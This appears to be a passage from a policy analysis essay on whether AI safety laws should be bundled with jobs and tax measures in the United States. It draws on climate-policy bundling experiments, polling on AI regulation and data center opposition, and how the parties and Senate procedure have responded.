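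Hoes and Gilardi (2025) reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that headlines about catastrophic AI risks made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, including job losses, and this concern stayed higher than concern about catastrophe throughout. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result was borderline after adjusting for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

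So people can worry about both dangers at once, which removes one objection to a broad message. But participants answered immediately after reading a few headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, notes that the experiment does not settle how such warnings affect funding and regulators' attention. Congress has a limited number of hearings, and a committee that spends a month on unemployment may not get to model testing.

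### Lessons from climate policy

No published experiment has tested whether attaching a jobs package to an AI safety law gains or loses support. The closest evidence comes from climate policy, where supporters of the Green New Deal wanted to combine cuts in emissions with measures on wages, housing and health care. Earlier campaigners had tried to build a coalition of leaders from both parties, but Green New Deal supporters sought voters who didn't think of themselves as environmentalists, even at the risk of losing conservatives.

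*Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested whether adding economic and social programs to climate policy raises support, using a representative sample of 2,476 Americans in the summer of 2019. Each participant saw three pairs of climate packages and chose one package from each pair. The packages were random combinations of social programs, economic programs, carbon taxes, costs and sponsors, so the researchers could work out how much each element changed the chance that people would choose a package.

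| Added to the package | Change in how often people chose it | Effect among Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 points | No clear change |
| Affordable housing | +11 points | No clear change |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 points | No clear change |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 points | No clear change |
| Free college tuition | +8 points | Chose it less often |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 points | Chose it less often |
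| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 points | No clear change |

Every addition raised overall support, mainly because Democrats liked it, but cost mattered even more. A package that raised a household's energy bill by $35 a month had 12 points less support than one that raised it by $10, enough to cancel out the gain from a job guarantee. At $55 a month the loss was 21 points. If voters react to AI in the same way, a tax on AI use that companies pass on to their customers could lose more support than the benefits it funds would gain.

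A later experiment had a less encouraging result. *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2021 survey of 2,521 American adults, half of them liberal and half conservative. They rated their support for four climate policies from 0 (strongly oppose) to 1 (strongly support). One group saw the policies alone, and each of the other groups saw them combined with something extra. Nobody had to choose between packages.

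Adding economic redistribution to the package made no difference to support (0.00), and neither did adding spending on roads and bridges (−0.01). The redistribution measures included higher taxes on households earning over $400,000 and monthly cash payments to citizens, both close to ideas that AI companies have discussed. Adding social justice measures lowered support by 0.05, because conservatives liked the package less and liberals did not like it more. Adding a pause on new environmental regulations, which was meant to attract conservatives, lowered support by 0.08, because liberals' support fell and conservatives' support did not rise. That drop is equivalent to about one person in four moving down one answer on the four-point scale.

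The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest, because they gave participants different choices. Bergquist's participants had to pick one of two packages, so a conservative who disliked both might have picked the one with a job guarantee without wanting either to become law. Marshall's participants could oppose a policy, which is closer to the decision facing a senator who might support a testing law and then learns that it also contains a wealth fund. Neither experiment showed that economic measures clearly won over conservatives, but several of the measures did not put them off. A lab that wanted to attach an economic measure to a safety law would therefore do better with wage insurance or job guarantees than with government health insurance, and better still with a measure that did not raise anyone's bills.

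Congress joined climate policy to economic policy in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which combined clean energy subsidies with lower drug prices and a minimum tax on large corporations. The law passed without a single Republican vote. In 2025, the energy subsidies had too little Republican support to stop a Republican Congress from cutting many of them short.

### Is AI safety already partisan?

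Americans were divided by party over climate policy long before anyone proposed combining it with a minimum wage. Opinion on AI regulation is less divided. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025 and found strong support for regulating AI in all seven countries. Neither left-right position nor trust in government had a detectable effect on that support, and people who trusted technology firms wanted regulation about as much as people who didn't.

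Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first, and ideology made no difference here either. People's views of how risky AI is mattered more. These results combine seven very different countries, and "left" means something different in China than in the United States.

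In Annenberg's summer survey of Americans, 80% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. This favors the narrow strategy of supporting safety rules alone. Most Republicans already want more regulation, so adding taxes that many of them dislike puts their support at risk.

However, voters can want more regulation without caring much about it. When Trippenbach's organization surveyed five countries in 2025, people ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Politicians seldom lose an election over something voters rank that low. Supporters of the two strategies therefore disagree partly about what they lack. Those who favor a narrow message think they need more votes in Congress, while those who favor a broad one think they need more people who care enough to demand those votes.

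### What data center protests are about

In his June essay, Amodei described hostility to data centers as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He thought society should discuss those anxieties directly, or they would keep emerging in other forms. If he is right, an AI company might reduce opposition to its data centers by doing something about jobs.

Opposition to AI data centers is large. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, stalled or failed to get approval in the first three months of 2026. The share of people opposed depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put it at 71% in March, while an Annenberg survey that ended the same month and let people answer that they were neither for nor against put it at 49%.

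Some evidence supports Amodei's view that data centers are a symbol. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, in which only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. Most had never seen or heard one. In a University of Virginia experiment reported in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), people judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills on their own advantages and drawbacks, but judged data centers based on their view of the whole AI industry.

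The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, reports in *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) that attaching such rules to a local data center cut opposition from 57% to 38%. The comparison was with a data center that had no AI-specific rules, so people who had never thought about safety rules could have been reacting to learning that the rules might be missing.

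When pollsters let opponents give their own reasons, though, most talk about the data centers themselves. Half of the opponents in Gallup's poll mentioned the use of resources, chiefly water and energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. The blogger Andy Masley, who worries about AI safety, calculated from Gallup's categories that between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI. Online arguments are similar. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), 42.8% of the opposing arguments on Reddit concerned resources, and another 34.2% concerned secrecy or disputes over where to build.

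Annenberg's polling also casts doubt on Amodei's explanation. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026, while opinions of AI hardly changed. People who used AI heavily were more hopeful about its effect on the country than people who never used it, yet about 60% of both groups opposed a data center nearby. General unease about AI could explain why many people started out hostile, but it can't easily explain a 12-point rise in four months. News coverage of data centers' water and electricity use might explain that rise.

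Amodei is partly right, because higher electricity bills are an economic worry too. In a July poll of 2,202 registered voters commissioned by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, 77% were concerned about higher bills, and the same share were concerned about taxpayer subsidies and about deals made without public input (ARI, 2026). Longer unemployment benefits would not help with any of these, but Amodei's other suggestion, that AI companies should pay for the rate increases they cause, would help with the first.

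Jobs can also be a reason to want a data center. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) describes the town of Jay, Maine, which had struggled to find a use for a paper mill that closed in 2023 and had approved a data center on the site. When the legislature passed an 18-month ban on large data centers, the governor vetoed it because it made no exception for Jay. In Gallup's poll, 55% of people who favored a local data center mentioned job opportunities.

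Masley warned that any movement hoping to use the backlash would be wrong to assume "secret motives" were driving it. He admitted that his own explanation was convenient for him. ARI has taken people's stated complaints more literally, by polling on a "Data Center Bill of Rights" that would include affordable electricity, transparent agreements and a say in the process. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2607091* (2026), 73% of voters supported it. But those voters were supporting protection from data centers, and a safety group would still have to persuade them to care about testing models.

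### How the parties have responded

Congress had passed neither of Anthropic's June proposals by early December 2026, so the best evidence of how the parties received them is what individual politicians did. Few treated the two proposals as a package.

The politicians who took up the economic proposals were mostly on the left, and they wanted more than Anthropic had recommended. Senator Sanders introduced his wealth fund bill eight days after Anthropic published its plan, and Senator Warren used the industry's warnings to argue for her own tax proposals. Not all Democrats agree with them. At an Axios summit in Washington, Senator Mark Warner called Sanders's proposal for a moratorium on new data centers "idiocy", according to Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear*. He also warned AI executives that both "the left and the right's pitchforks" were coming for them if they ignored people's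 fears.

Republicans are more divided over AI than the two parties' usual positions would suggest. Bannon, like Sanders, attacks it as a threat to working people. Hawley told the same summit that voters would punish lawmakers who let technology companies "run roughshod" over them. The White House has been more cautious. When Axios pressed Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, about jobs and child safety, he kept returning to a promise to protect consumers from higher energy costs. In June Amodei thanked the Trump administration for an executive order that moved "incrementally" toward a larger government role in AI, but by September Trump was dismissing efforts to limit the technology.

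The Business Times reported that sweeping Democratic victories in November's midterm elections and growing public concern had made Congress more likely to pass a law on AI safety. It did not report a similar change in the prospects for unemployment benefits or taxes on AI. The new members take their seats in January, so the new Congress has not yet voted on the issue.

Amodei's requests have become narrower since the election. On 30 November he asked Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators inside AI companies and make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The priorities The Business Times listed from his essay did not include jobs. Adding the export controls he supports to the annual defense bill would also be bundling, but it would attach a narrow measure to a law both parties expect to pass.

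The Senate's rules are another reason to keep the two halves of Anthropic's plan apart. A simple majority of the Senate can change taxes and spending through a procedure called reconciliation, as Democrats did when they extended unemployment benefits in 2021. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. A requirement to test AI models has little to do with the budget, so senators could probably strike it from a reconciliation bill. If a single bill contained both halves, the benefits would need 60 votes as well.

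Both the economic measures and the safety rules also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, Democrats cannot pass a testing law by themselves, however popular the economic measures they attach to it.
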